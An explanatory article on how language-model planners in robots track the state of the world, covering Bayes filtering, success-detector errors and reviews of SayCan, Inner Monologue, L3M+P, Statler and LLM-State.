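# Language models as state estimators in robot control loops

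## The robot's loop, the state and the estimate of the state

In a robot control loop, a robot senses its surroundings, selects an action, carries it out and senses again. In many recent robots, the action is selected by a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. In the simplest arrangement, the model receives no sensor data, only a written account of what the robot has seen and done. If the account describes a sponge in the robot's gripper when the gripper is empty, the model selects actions as if the robot were holding the sponge.

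Engineers have long worked on state estimation, the problem of working out the present situation from incomplete and unreliable evidence. *Probabilistic robotics* (Thrun, Burgard and Fox, 2005) traces the roots of its modern form in robotics to the Kalman filter of 1960, which tracks quantities such as position as numbers with error margins. Two systems from Google's robotics researchers do part of this job in ordinary sentences. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) described SayCan, in which a language model rates the robot's available actions by how useful each would be as the next step. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) then fed written reports of what had happened back to the model.

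### One errand, step by step

Suppose someone tells a one-armed kitchen robot on wheels to throw away the can and bring a sponge, which takes several steps. The robot has a set of skills, which are short actions, such as "pick up the sponge", that engineers have trained or programmed beforehand and labelled in plain words. The language model acts as the planner, reading the instruction and choosing one skill. The robot's control software then moves the wheels, arm and gripper. Cameras and other sensors record the result, and other software turns their readings into text. A success detector reports whether the skill achieved its intended result ("pick up the can: success"). A scene description lists or describes what the sensors show ("on the counter: can, sponge, cup"). The planner receives this text and chooses again, and the loop continues until the planner chooses "done".

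If nothing goes wrong, the errand takes eight choices: find the can, pick it up, go to the bin, put the can in the bin, go to the sink, pick up the sponge, bring it to the person, and declare the errand done. The state record is the text that the planner reads at each choice. In some systems it is little more than a list of the skills chosen so far, while others add a line of feedback after each skill.

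The fourth choice makes sense only if the robot is at the bin with the can in its gripper. The can may have slipped out on the way from the counter. If the slip isn't in the record, the planner will still choose "put the can in the bin", and the robot will open an empty gripper over the bin.

### What the camera leaves out

Thrun and colleagues think of state as all the aspects of the robot and its environment that can affect the future. They say a complete state, which makes all earlier facts unnecessary for prediction, would include the memory of the robot's computer and the contents of nearby people's brains. Practical systems therefore use a small subset. For a planner, the useful subset is the facts about the world and the task that matter for choosing the next action. In the errand, these are the positions of the can, the sponge and the robot, what the gripper holds, and which parts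 of the instruction remain undone.

Now suppose somebody tidied the kitchen before the robot arrived, and the can is in a closed drawer. The camera shows a bare counter and a row of drawer fronts, and it would show the same picture if the can were one drawer further along or in the next room. Each of these states calls for a different action. This problem is called partial observability, which means that the observations carry some information about the state but not enough to determine it. Huang and colleagues encountered this problem on a cluttered table, where a robot arm had to stack and sort objects. When the planner received a list of objects only at the start, the common failures came largely from objects that were out of sight at that moment and so were missing from the list and the plan.

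Taking more pictures does not remove the difficulty, because some of what matters has already happened. A robot with an empty gripper, facing a bin whose swinging lid is shut, may have just thrown the can away or may not have found it yet. The picture is the same in both cases, so a planner that chose from the picture alone would choose the same skill in both and be wrong in one. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, make the general point with a robot in an office building. If the robot maps its latest observation straight to an action, it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same and is prone to getting stuck in loops.

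Memory repairs much of this, as a small example of theirs shows. Four squares lie in a row from west to east. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east or west works nine times in ten and otherwise takes the robot the opposite way. At either end, a move into the wall leaves the robot where it is. At the start, the robot could be on any of the three plain squares, each with probability one third. It moves east and sees no goal, and the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It moves east again and still sees no goal, and they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The camera has shown the same plain square throughout, so the robot could narrow down its position only by combining its observations with the actions that preceded them.

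Kaelbling and colleagues treat such cases as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. A POMDP specifies the possible states, actions and observations, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation after each action and resulting state, and a reward for each action in each state. They split the controller into a state estimator, which condenses past actions and observations into a summary, and a policy, which uses the summary to choose the next action.

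This split is less clear when the planner is a language model, because the model that chooses the next skill often does part of the state estimation too. The success detector and the scene description supply observations, but the model often has to infer the current state from a log. The log may contain the lines "picked up the can", "went to the bin" and "opened the gripper" but no line stating that the can is in the bin, so the model has to infer where the can is.

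Whichever component produces the estimate, it has to include everything from the past that bears on the robot's next choice. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, because the rest of the history adds nothing once the summary is known. It need not be long, since it can leave out details such as the route the wheels took across the kitchen. But if it leaves out the fact that the second drawer was empty, the robot may well open that drawer again.

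### A single estimate and a belief

A state estimate is what the system takes the state to be, such as "the can is in the second drawer", and it may be wrong. A belief, in the technical sense, is a probability distribution over possible states, such as 0.6 for the second drawer, 0.3 for the first and 0.1 for anywhere else. The term doesn't imply that the system has a mind. Keeping only the most probable state discards the information about how far to rely on it.

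Acting only on the most likely state can lead to a poor decision, as a game analysed by Kaelbling and colleagues shows. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The player may also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. A player who starts at even odds and hears the tiger on the left should put the probability that it is there at 0.85. A player who acted only on the most likely state would then open the right door, for an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5 points, which is much worse than losing 1 point to listen again. Over a long game, the best policy is to keep listening until one side has been indicated two more times than the other. If listening is only 65% reliable, the lead has to be five.

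A state record could express doubt in words ("the can is probably in the second drawer"). Huang and colleagues' planner did not include text about the uncertainty of its feedback, but they listed this as a possible later improvement. A first step would be to mark entries "unknown", and some planning programs of the 1990s allowed every fact to be true, false or unknown. Kaelbling and colleagues object that three values leave no room for degrees. Someone who is fairly sure of a lock's combination might reasonably try it before looking it up, but neither "known" nor "unknown" describes how sure they are.

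### The Bayes filter

The Bayes filter is the standard procedure for updating a belief, and a written record can be compared with it. The filter starts from the old belief b(s), which assigns a probability to each state s, and takes in one action a and one observation o.

The prediction step updates the belief from the action that the robot issued, before any new observation arrives:

b⁻(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

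For each possible new state s′, the formula takes every old state s, multiplies its probability by the chance that action a leads from s to s′, and adds up the results. The correction step then brings in the observation:

b′(s′) = η × P(o | s′) × b⁻(s′)

Here P(o | s′) is the chance of observation o if the new state is s′, and η is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The two steps account for two effects that Thrun and colleagues describe: acting tends to lose information, because motors and surroundings are unpredictable, and sensing tends to add it.

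When the robot reaches for the sponge, two states matter: the sponge is in the gripper, or the gripper is empty. In this example, whose figures are invented, the grasp succeeds 70% of the time, and the success detector reports success after 90% of good grasps and 20% of failed ones. The gripper is certainly empty before the attempt, so the prediction step assigns a probability of 0.70 to the sponge being in the gripper and 0.30 to the gripper being empty. The detector then reports success.

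| State | After prediction | Chance of a success report | Product | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge in gripper | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Gripper empty | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.69, and dividing each by 0.69 gives the last column. The detector's report of success raises the probability of a good grasp from 0.70 to 0.91. If the detector had reported failure, the same arithmetic would give 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.24), or about 0.23, so the sponge would still be in the gripper nearly one time in four.

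A typical written record of the same event gains the line "pick up the sponge: success", which in effect replaces 0.91 with 1. That leaves no reason to check the gripper before the robot drives off. A record that lists only the skills chosen so far is even cruder, because it amounts to a prediction step that assumes every skill always works, with no correction step after it.

Thrun and colleagues warn against this kind of rounding with an example. A robot with an unreliable camera starts with a probability of 0.5 that a door is open. One reading of "open" raises it to 0.75, and a push followed by a second such reading raises it to 0.983. They write that this may look high enough to act on, but that the robot should still account for both possibilities when a mistake would have serious consequences. Students work through the second step of this example in the University of Chicago's *Class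 Meeting 03*, a session on robot state estimation.

Someone has to measure how often the skill succeeds and how often the detector errs, because the filter's estimate depends on both rates. If the grasp succeeds only 30% of the time, the same success report from the same detector raises the probability of a good grasp to only 0.66.

The filter also makes the Markov assumption, which is that the state is complete, so earlier observations add nothing to a prediction of the next one. Suppose the robot checks its gripper a second time and the detector again reports success. If the two checks err independently, the probability of success rises from 0.91 to 0.98. If both use the same camera from the same bad angle, the second may repeat the first's mistake, and the probability should hardly change. Thrun and colleagues say that Bayes filters have proved surprisingly robust to violations of the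 assumption. They advise choosing the state so that whatever it omits has nearly random effects. The effect of a bad camera angle is not random, because it biases every reading in the same direction.

### Two kinds of wrong report

A success detector reports whether a skill succeeded or failed, so it can be wrong in two ways. It can report success when the skill failed (a false success report, or false positive) or failure when the skill succeeded (a false failure report, or false negative).

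After a false failure report, the planner typically orders another attempt, which is the drawback Huang and colleagues name. Extra attempts often do little harm, though a robot that opens its gripper to try again will drop the sponge it was holding. After a false success report, the planner moves on, and the robot sets off for the person while the sponge is still by the sink. Huang and colleagues describe such reports as adding partial observability to the environment. The sponge may be in plain view of the camera, but a planner that reads only the record doesn't receive that information.

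In the worked example, the detector reports success after 20% of failed grasps, regardless of the robot's skill. The share of success reports that are false does depend on skill. If the robot succeeds at 70% of its grasps, the detector issues 69 success reports per 100 grasps, and 6 of them (about 9%) are false. If the robot succeeds at 30%, the detector issues 41, and 14 of them (about 34%) are false. The planner receives only the reports, so the chance that a success report misleads it is this share, not the 20%.

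Plain accuracy, the share of all reports that are correct, can make a detector look better than it is. If a skill works 90% of the time, a detector that always reports success is right 90% of the time but never catches a failure. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly. The detector that always reports success scores 1.00 on successes and 0.00 on failures, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as guessing. The detector in the worked example scores 0.90 and 0.80, which average to 0.85. This average does not show which kind of error a detector makes more often. A detector that judged 80% of successes and 90% of failures correctly would also score 0.85, but it would issue half as many false success reports on the same grasps.

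## How SayCan and Inner Monologue tell the planner what happened

SayCan's language model reads the instruction and a list of the skills chosen so far, but the list doesn't record whether each skill worked. The camera influences the next choice through a separate component, which adds nothing to the text the model reads. Inner Monologue keeps the list and adds reports of what happened. How useful these reports are depends on their source, which in several experiments was a person or a simulator.

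### SayCan's scoring rule

At each step, SayCan gives every skill two scores. The first is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's label, such as "pick up the can", as the next words of the text. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) points out that this limits the model to a fixed set of options. GPT-3, an earlier language model that could answer freely, suggested using a vacuum cleaner on a spilled drink, though the robot might not be able to use one.

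The second score comes from a value function, which estimates from the current camera image how likely a skill is to succeed if the robot starts it now. Ahn and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a program attempts a skill many times and receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected reward is therefore the probability of success.

SayCan multiplies the two scores and selects the skill π with the highest product:

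P(c_π | s, ℓ_π) × P(ℓ_π | i, ℓ₀, …, ℓₙ₋₁)

In the first factor, c_π is the event that the skill succeeds, s is the current state and ℓ_π is the skill's label. In the second, i is the instruction and ℓ₀ to ℓₙ₋₁ are the labels of the skills chosen so far. The rule assumes that a skill that succeeds advances the instruction with the probability given by the language model, and that a skill that fails does not advance it. In one demonstration by Ahn and colleagues, the language model scored "pick up the sponge" highest, but the value function rated that skill infeasible at that moment, so the robot went to find a sponge first.

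The robot in these experiments used a learned value function only for picking things up. For driving, Ahn and colleagues based the second score on the distance to the destination. They also assumed that the positions of all objects were known, so "find a sponge" meant driving to a stored location without searching. They fixed the score for putting something down at 1.0, because they found that the language model's score was enough to ensure the robot did this only after picking something up. (Earlier in the same appendix, they contradict this by basing the score on the state of the gripper.) They gave "done" a score of 0.1 so that the robot would stop when no other skill was feasible.

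### A list of steps without outcomes

After the robot runs a skill, the software appends the skill's label to the text as the next numbered step and starts scoring again. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan cannot easily react when a skill fails despite having a high value.

Suppose that on the can-and-sponge errand the robot closes its gripper beside the can and misses it. The text now reads "1. find a can, 2. pick up the can", as it would after a successful grasp. Say the language model gives 0.85 to "go to the bin" and 0.03 to a second attempt at the can, since none of the worked examples in SayCan's prompt repeats a pick. (All the scores in this example are invented.) The can is still visible, so the value function rates a second attempt at 0.95, and it rates the drive to the bin at 0.90. The products are about 0.77 for the bin and 0.03 for the can, so the robot drives to the bin.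 There, "put down the can" fits the text and has a fixed value of 1.0. The robot opens its empty gripper, and SayCan adds the step to the list as if the can were in the bin.

The camera image contained the relevant information throughout, but the value function estimates whether a skill could work now, not whether the last one worked. Its value is at most 1 and multiplies the language model's score, so no image could have raised the second attempt's score above 0.03. The image could have changed the choice only by lowering the drive's value below about 0.034, and that value is based on distance, which does not depend on what the gripper holds.

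### What SayCan's success rates measure

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, which ranged from single skills to tasks of more than ten steps. The planner was PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had also learned its skills, the system chose a correct plan for 84% of the instructions and carried out 74% successfully. In a real office kitchen, it chose a correct plan for 81% and carried out 60% successfully.

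Three people rated each run, and two of them had to agree. For the 84% figure, they judged only whether the chosen skills could achieve the instruction, not whether the robot carried them out successfully, so a plan that continues to the bin after a missed grasp can count as correct. The 84% therefore measures how well SayCan plans if every skill works, and is little evidence of how well the system keeps track of the world after a failure.

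The gap between the two figures, about 10 instructions in the mock kitchen and 21 in the real one, gives a rough count of the cases in which the plan was right but the robot failed to carry it out. Some of these might have succeeded if the planner had received feedback about the failure, but only where another attempt could work. On 21 requests that involved drawers, every plan was correct but only a third of the executions succeeded, mainly because the robot did not open the drawer wide enough or did not close it completely.

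The value functions supplied information about the state that the text lacked. When Ahn and colleagues removed them and chose by the language model's score alone, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. The effect was largest on a group of 11 instructions that tested different starting conditions, where 18% of plans were correct with the language model alone and 64% with the value functions. For example, the robot received the same instruction to put a can on the far counter when it began beside the person, at the table, at the table with the can in its gripper, or already at the counter with the can. Ichter and Hausman report that with FLAN, a smaller language model, the share of correct plans across all the instructions also rose when the value functions were used, from 38% to 70%.

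Long tasks exposed a different weakness. On the 15 longest instructions, Ahn and colleagues counted 73% correct plans and 47% successful executions. Most of the planning failures occurred because the language model stopped too early, for example after bringing the first of two objects. This can happen even when every skill succeeds and the list is accurate, because the model can still misidentify which parts of the instruction remain undone.

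### Three kinds of feedback

In Inner Monologue, Huang and colleagues describe earlier planners of this type as one-directional, because the language model affects the robot but receives nothing back. They study three kinds of feedback: success detection, passive scene description and active scene description. Passive scene description arrives without a request and in a fixed form, usually a list of objects. Active scene description answers a question the language model has asked. The answer can come from a person or another model and can take any form.

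A success report covers only the last skill, while a scene description covers the current state of the world. Inner Monologue illustrates the difference in one of the worked examples in its prompt for a simulated table. The robot has to move a cyan, a yellow and a brown block to one corner, and after each action the planner receives a list of the goals achieved so far. When the robot places the brown block, that block joins the list and the cyan block drops out, as would happen if the arm had knocked the cyan block away. The planner then moves the cyan block again. A success detector would have correctly reported that the brown block was in place, but nothing would have prompted the planner to return to the cyan one.

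For active questions, Inner Monologue lets the language model choose after each planning step whether to continue or ask. In one example, a robot emptying a drawer asks whether it has taken everything out. The person replies that the cola is still there, and the planner has the robot try again to take it out. Like listening at the doors in the tiger game, asking a question takes time but can prevent a mistake. However, the prompt gives neither a penalty for asking nor the probability of each state, so the model has no figures for working out when asking is worthwhile. Inner Monologue presents this as a case study, with people answering the questions.

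### Who supplied the reports

Huang and colleagues built three versions of the system, one for a simulated table, one for a real table with a robot arm, and one for the kitchen robot that SayCan had used. The word "success" in the prompt was based on very different evidence in each version.

| Setting | Success report | Scene description |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated table | Script with access to the true object positions | The same script, checking which goals were met |
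| Real table | Object detector and a distance threshold | Object detector, with lists of objects now hidden or already moved |
| Kitchen | Two models based on CLIP | A person naming the objects in the camera's view |

In the simulation, a pick-and-place action onto another object counted as a success if the moved object ended up higher than the other object and less than 4 cm from it horizontally. The script that checked this took both positions from the simulator, so perception errors could not affect the result.

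The real table had no such source, so Huang and colleagues used MDETR, a program that finds objects named in a caption and draws a box around each one in the image. The success detector compared the centre of the box after the action with the intended position. It accepted a difference of up to 3 cm when the robot stacked blocks and 10 cm when it sorted fruit and bottles onto plates. The limits had to be loose, even though the blocks were only 4 cm wide, because the centre of the box often did not match the centre of the block, and a piece of toy fruit could roll across the plate before it came to rest. With loose limits, the detector reports fewer good placements as failures but accepts some bad ones. It checked only horizontal position, so unlike the simulated detector, it did not test whether one block was on top of another.

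### The two models in the kitchen detector

In the kitchen, a distance threshold would not have been enough to detect success, because the detector had to cover driving, drawers and many kinds of object. Huang and colleagues trained two models based on CLIP, which converts images and text into lists of numbers that a program can compare. The first, the "foresight" model, takes an image from before the skill, an image from after it and the label of the skill the robot was attempting, and outputs the probability that the attempt succeeded. They trained it on recorded attempts, some made under human remote control and some by the robot alone.

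A model of this kind can report success when the robot has done the wrong thing. If the planner selects "pick up the cola" and the gripper closes on a lemonade, the second image still shows a can in the gripper, much as it would after the right grasp. To reduce false success reports, Inner Monologue adds a "hindsight" model, which receives the same two images without the label and estimates how likely it is that each of the robot's skills was the one performed. The system counts a success only if the foresight probability exceeds a threshold and the hindsight model's most probable skill is the intended one.

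The second test makes false success reports rarer and false failure reports more common. In the previous section's example, the detector reported success after 90% of good grasps and 20% of failed ones. Suppose a hindsight model picks the intended skill after 90% of good grasps and 30% of failed ones, and its errors are independent of the detector's. Together they report success after 81% of good grasps and 6% of failed ones. For a robot that succeeds at 70% of its grasps, the chance that the sponge is in the gripper after a success report rises from 91% to 97%. But the chance that it is there after a failure report also rises, from 23% to 32%, so more of the repeated attempts are unnecessary.

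These rates are invented, and assuming independence is optimistic because both models use the same two images. But *PaLM-E* (2023) does report the expected trade-off for a similar CLIP detector. Adding a hindsight model raised the detector's precision (the share of its positive reports that were right) from 0.50 to 1.00 and lowered its recall (the share of actual positives it found) from 0.95 to 0.80.

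### Failure in the text, and success as silence

The detector's output has to reach the planner as text. In the kitchen, the software writes "[success: no]" after a skill when the foresight probability falls below the threshold. The worked examples in the prompt printed in Inner Monologue contain this mark ten times, and each time the next line repeats the same skill. "[success: yes]" never appears, so the planner has to take a line without a mark as a success.

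Both systems' prompts include an example in which someone asks the robot to move a sponge from the counter to the sink. SayCan's version has five steps: find a sponge, pick it up, go to the sink, put it down, done. In Inner Monologue's version, the robot tries to pick up the sponge three times. The first two attempts are marked "[success: no]" and the third is unmarked, after which the robot goes to the sink. The planner learns from this example to retry a failed pick.

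If the detector misses a failure, the software adds no mark, and the line is identical to one for a success. For that step, the record is no better than SayCan's. A missing mark could also mean that the detector did not run. Two of the worked examples repeat a pick (of a knife and of a bag of peanuts) with no failure mark on the first attempt, so even in the model's own examples, an unmarked pick does not always mean that the object is in the gripper.

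The mark also omits the detector's confidence. If the threshold were 0.5, attempts rated 0.55 and 0.99 would both go unmarked, provided the hindsight model agreed.

A scene description sometimes makes up for a missing failure mark. In another worked example, the robot tries to pick up a water, and the list that follows contains tea, grapefruit soda and kettle chips. The planner switches to the grapefruit soda because the water is not on the list, even though there is no "[success: no]". This fails in the sponge example. The camera can see the sponge both on the counter and in the gripper, so the list reads "[scene: sponge]" after both the failed first attempt and the successful third one, and only the failure mark distinguishes them.

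In its experiments with a real robot at a table, Inner Monologue recorded the outcome after every action as "Successful action: True" or "Successful action: False". A planner that trusts its record would be misled just as badly by a false "True" as by silence that wrongly implies success. But with explicit reports, an engineer or a program that checks the log can distinguish a favourable report from a missing one.

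### What the feedback achieved

The largest gain came in the real tabletop experiment, where Huang and colleagues ran each of two tasks ten times. A planner that received a list of objects only at the start completed 4 of the 20 runs, while one that received success reports and updated lists completed 18. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs. All the reports came from the robot's own sensors and software, so this is the best evidence from the three experiments that automatic feedback can keep a written record usable.

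However, the tasks made feedback nearly indispensable. In the stacking task, two of the three blocks already formed a tower, and the upper one hid the lower. A planner without an updated list had no record of the hidden block, and Huang and colleagues put its chance of finishing at 50% for that reason alone. They also shifted the arm's picking positions at random so that grasps would fail more often. The appendix gives these shifts a standard deviation of 1.5 cm for stacking and 0.7 cm for sorting, but the main text gives different values. The 70-point difference therefore measures the value of feedback when objects are hidden and grasps fail often. Feedback would presumably help less if every object were visible and the arm were reliable.

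In the kitchen, Huang and colleagues again used PaLM as the planner and tested eight instructions, such as "put a coke in the top drawer". In some runs, people interfered with the robot to make its skills fail. Over 120 evaluations, with and without interference, Inner Monologue reports a success rate of 30.8% for SayCan, 48.7% with success detection added, and 60.4% with success detection and object lists.

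The 30.8% is not comparable to the 74% that Ahn and colleagues measured for SayCan, because they used different instructions and did not deliberately make skills fail. Each method's total also depends on how many of its runs included disturbances, because failure reports help a planner only when something fails.

The 18-point difference between SayCan and success detection could also be partly chance. If the 120 evaluations were divided evenly among the three methods, each method had about 40 runs, and if those runs were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 11 points. The 30-point difference between SayCan and the full system would be nearly three standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

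The first part of the gain, from 30.8% to 48.7%, came from software, the CLIP-based detector. The rest, up to 60.4%, came from lists of objects named by a person looking through the robot's camera. Huang and colleagues used a person to find out how much accurate lists could contribute. They also tried two automatic object detectors on ten kitchen episodes, and both were less accurate than the person. The 60.4% therefore depended on human help. A fully automatic version might have scored between 48.7% and 60.4%, or below 48.7% if wrong lists confused the planner.

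In the simulation, success reports came from true positions. Huang and colleagues ran eight tasks there, with 50 episodes each, and the reports did not improve the success rate on three of them. The rate went from 30% to 28% on one, from 52% to 46% on another, and stayed at 20% on the third. The two declines amount to only one and three episodes, so they are not evidence that the reports did harm. But the results do suggest that even accurate success reports are sometimes of little use. They do not reveal a block that a later action has knocked out of place, and trying again achieves little if the arm keeps failing at the same placement. The planner may also fail to act on a report.

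Scripts or people wrote the scene descriptions in two of the three settings, so the planner was working from descriptions that were nearly always right. Those results don't show how the same planner would perform if it depended on its own camera. Success rates for whole tasks also don't show how often a report was wrong along the way, or how often the planner recovered from a wrong one. Automatic success detection is still much less accurate than the simulator's script. The strongest of the 13 detectors tested in *FailBench* (2026) reached a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77.

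### In what sense the language model estimates the state

The language model does not perceive the scene itself in either system. Perception models, scripts and people produce the reports, and the language model combines them with the instruction and the list of past skills. In the kitchen, it chooses the next skill based on the log, without first writing down its estimate of the state. An engineer can only find out whether that estimate places the can in the bin by asking the planner or inferring it from what the planner does next.

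After the robot had completed a task, Huang and colleagues asked the language model questions about the scene, although its prompt contained no examples of such questions. They found that it could often answer correctly by combining past actions with the feedback. They give examples but do not measure how often this works. Still, the examples are fairly direct evidence that the model can extract the current state from a log, rather than only continue a familiar pattern of steps.

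How much the language model has to combine varies. SayCan splits the state estimate between the language model, which uses the list of skills without the image, and the value function, which uses the image without the list. The two are combined only by multiplying their outputs. In Inner Monologue's kitchen, the language model has to work out from scattered marks and object lists what the gripper holds and what it has already delivered. On the real table, a script tracks some of this information by listing blocks that have gone out of sight and, in the sorting task, objects that the robot has already moved to a plate. Inner Monologue reports that the planner needed the second list to stop at the right time.

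The language model has the least to do in the simulated table setting, because the script reports every goal that is currently met and the model only has to work out which ones are missing. But this is also the setting in which the model writes down its estimate of the state. After each list of completed goals, the prompt has a line for the robot's thought, such as "Yellow and brown blocks are not on the top left corner", and the next action follows from it. Huang and colleagues found these lines useful. The model reads them again at the next step, whether they are right or wrong.

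## State descriptions that a language model writes and updates

Inner Monologue's planner reads a log that grows with every skill the robot executes. Some later systems instead keep a state description, a text about the current situation that a language model rewrites as things change. On the can-and-sponge errand, the log has six entries by the time the robot picks up the sponge. A state description at that point might have three: the can is in the bin, the sponge is in the gripper, and the robot is at the sink.

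A state description is shorter than a full log and easier to use, but rewriting it discards evidence. If a log contains "put the can in the bin: success" followed by an object list with the can still on the counter, a careful reader can spot the contradiction, which would be impossible if the description contained only "can: in the bin". It therefore matters whether an update is triggered by the command the robot received, a report of the command's outcome, or a new image. An update from the command alone corresponds to the Bayes filter's prediction step, while a report or an image makes a correction step possible.

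In *L3M+P*, Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue against using a log for household robots that work over long periods. A log of what people tell the robot about events in the house can grow without limit, and the researchers expect a language model to make things up more often as the log grows. L3M+P instead keeps a graph of facts, such as which table a pen lies on, and updates it after a person's remark or a sensor reading. After a remark, GPT-4o lists the facts to remove and add, and a program checks that they have a permitted form.

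In a text simulation of a household, 98% of these updates were correct when a search procedure gave GPT-4o only the relevant part of the graph and the program checked the result. When GPT-4o read the whole graph without a check, 71.5% were correct. The experiment tests the argument only indirectly because it did not include a growing report, but GPT-4o did make more mistakes when it had more text to read. Many tasks did not depend on anything that had changed, so an agent that received no updates still produced working plans for 67.5% of all tasks, compared with 90% for the full system.

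### Statler's reader and writer

*Statler* (Yoneda, Fang and colleagues, 2023) divides the work between two copies of a language model with different prompts, a reader and a writer. The state description is in JSON, a text format of named fields that programs can process. For a table of blocks, it lists the objects, the relations between them (such as "cyan block is on yellow block") and whether each block is clean or dirty.

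Suppose a person asks the robot to put the cyan block on the yellow block. The reader receives this command with the current state and writes a short program. One line moves the block, and the next calls the writer with a sentence, here the command itself. The writer uses the old state and this sentence to produce the complete new state. It adds the relation between the two blocks and changes the yellow block from clean to dirty, because the cyan block was dirty and dirt spreads by touch. The software stores the new state and gives it to the reader with the next command.

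Yoneda and colleagues tested the benefit of updating a written state with a shell game, in which a ball lies under one of three cups, someone swaps the cups in pairs, and GPT-3 has to give the ball's final position. The state is a list such as [False, True, False], with "True" for the cup that hides the ball. In one version, the model read all the swaps and gave only the final list. In another, it read all the swaps and then wrote out every intermediate list. In the version closest to Statler, it wrote the new list after each swap, before reading the next. That version was always right after a single swap, and its lead over the others grew with the number of swaps. Because every swap happens exactly as described, the result shows that this method helps the model keep track of changes described in text, but not whether it helps on a real table, where a cup can slip out of the gripper.

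### Statler's results

Yoneda and colleagues tested the system in three simulated domains. Each domain had 20 episodes of 5 to 16 consecutive commands or questions. In the pick-and-place domain, the model had to remember where blocks were, for example to name the colour of the block under the pink one. In the disinfection domain, it had to track dirt that the robot could not see and account for a machine that cleaned any block placed inside it. In the weight domain, people described the blocks' relative weights and later asked the robot to make two bowls equally heavy.

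One baseline was Code-as-Policies, an earlier method in which a language model writes robot programs based on past actions but keeps no state. The other was a version of Code-as-Policies that worked out the intermediate states from the beginning at every step. The table gives the share of episodes completed, with the share of individual steps completed in brackets. An episode fails if any step fails.

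| Domain | Code-as-Policies | Code-as-Policies with written reasoning | Statler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place | 0% (54%) | 25% (76%) | 50% (88%) |
| Disinfection | 0% (68%) | 0% (20%) | 40% (82%) |
| Weight | 0% (84%) | 30% (88%) | 55% (93%) |

Across all three domains, Statler completed 29 of 60 episodes, and the version with written reasoning completed 11. In the disinfection domain, that version often exceeded the language model's limit on text length, so its score there partly reflects the short limits of models in 2023.

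Nearly all of Statler's advantage came from steps that required memory. It handled 74 of 101 such steps correctly, compared with 10 of 69 for plain Code-as-Policies. The totals differ because Yoneda and colleagues stopped counting at the first failure in each episode. On steps that needed no memory, Statler got 339 of 343 right. The evaluation checked only whether the model wrote the correct program, so these results, like those from the shell game, don't show how well Statler works when the arm drops things.

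Having a state seems to have mattered more than how the model learned to maintain it. The system completed 32 of the 60 episodes when Yoneda and colleagues replaced the writer's worked examples with a plain instruction to keep the JSON up to date, and 25 when a single model did both jobs. Either difference from the original system's 29 could easily be chance.

The writer also made errors that no gripper had caused. It invented conditions and positions for blocks that nobody had described, and it had trouble with the word "other" in "the other blocks are clean". Sometimes it marked a block as dirty merely because another block, clean or not, had landed on it. One printed episode shows the effect. The robot puts a clean black block on a clean blue one, and the writer marks both as dirty. The next command is to put all the dirty blocks on the table, and the reader moves four blocks instead of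 two. Given the state it received, the reader's program was correct. (A worked example in the printed prompt contains the opposite mistake: a dirty block lands on the yellow block, which stays "clean".)

The reader could also answer wrongly from a correct state. In another printed episode, the state showed the green block on the table and the white block on top of an orange one in a bowl, but the reader concluded that the green block was higher.

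In a real-world test, a robot arm stacked objects and covered them with coloured cups. Statler completed 4 of 10 episodes and 70% of the steps, while Code-as-Policies completed 2 of 10 episodes and 46% of the steps. A difference of two episodes is too small to show which system is better. Four of Statler's six failures came from the language model's reasoning, and the other two came from perception or handling the objects.

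One of the real episodes shows what a written state can add. A black cup hid the yellow block from the camera. Statler's state included the hidden block, and the robot removed the cup first. Code-as-Policies tried to pick up the block directly, and the object detector matched "yellow block" to a toy wheel with some yellow on it.

### After a missed grasp

In the design that Yoneda and colleagues describe, the writer receives only the old state and one sentence, with no image or report of whether the action succeeded. The reader puts that sentence in a call to the writer, in the same program that moves the arm. It writes this program before the arm moves, so the sentence cannot depend on the outcome. On the real table, the software used camera images to find objects for the arm, but in this design no information from those images reaches the writer.

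In Statler, only a person can correct the state. In one worked example, a person says that somebody took the brown block out of its bowl and dropped it on a dirty area. The reader passes this on, and the writer records that the brown block is on the table and dirty. Without such a remark, Statler predicts the result of each command and never checks the prediction. SayCan's list of chosen skills has the same weakness.

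Yoneda and colleagues did not test failed grasps, but the design implies what would happen. If the arm missed the dirty cyan block in the earlier example, the writer would still record that the cyan block is on the yellow block and that the yellow block is now dirty. Both entries would be false. If someone then asked for all the dirty blocks in one bowl, the robot would put the clean yellow block in with the dirty ones and make it dirty.

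A camera would correct only part of this error. Its images would show that the cyan block was still on the table, but not that the yellow block had stayed clean, because dirt is invisible in this domain. To correct the state fully, the writer would have to undo everything it had inferred from the failed move.

### LLM-State's attributes and summary

*LLM-State* (Chen, Xiao and Hsu, 2023) uses reports of outcomes as well as commands. Its state description lists objects with attributes that the language model chooses freely, such as "in microwave" and "warm". It also includes a prose summary of what the robot has done and why a recent action may have failed.

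In this system, GPT-4 first picks the objects that matter for the task from a list of everything detected, and it never removes an object it has added. It then writes the attributes and the summary, and plans several actions ahead. The robot carries out these actions one by one, and each returns a success or failure flag. GPT-4 updates the state when an action fails or when all the planned actions have succeeded.

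In one example, the robot puts a slice of bread in a toaster and fails to insert a second. The attributes record that the first slice is in the toaster and the second is in the robot's hand. The summary adds that the insertion may have failed because the toaster holds only one slice at a time. That explanation is a reason to take the first slice out rather than try again, which would be the obvious response to a failure mark alone.

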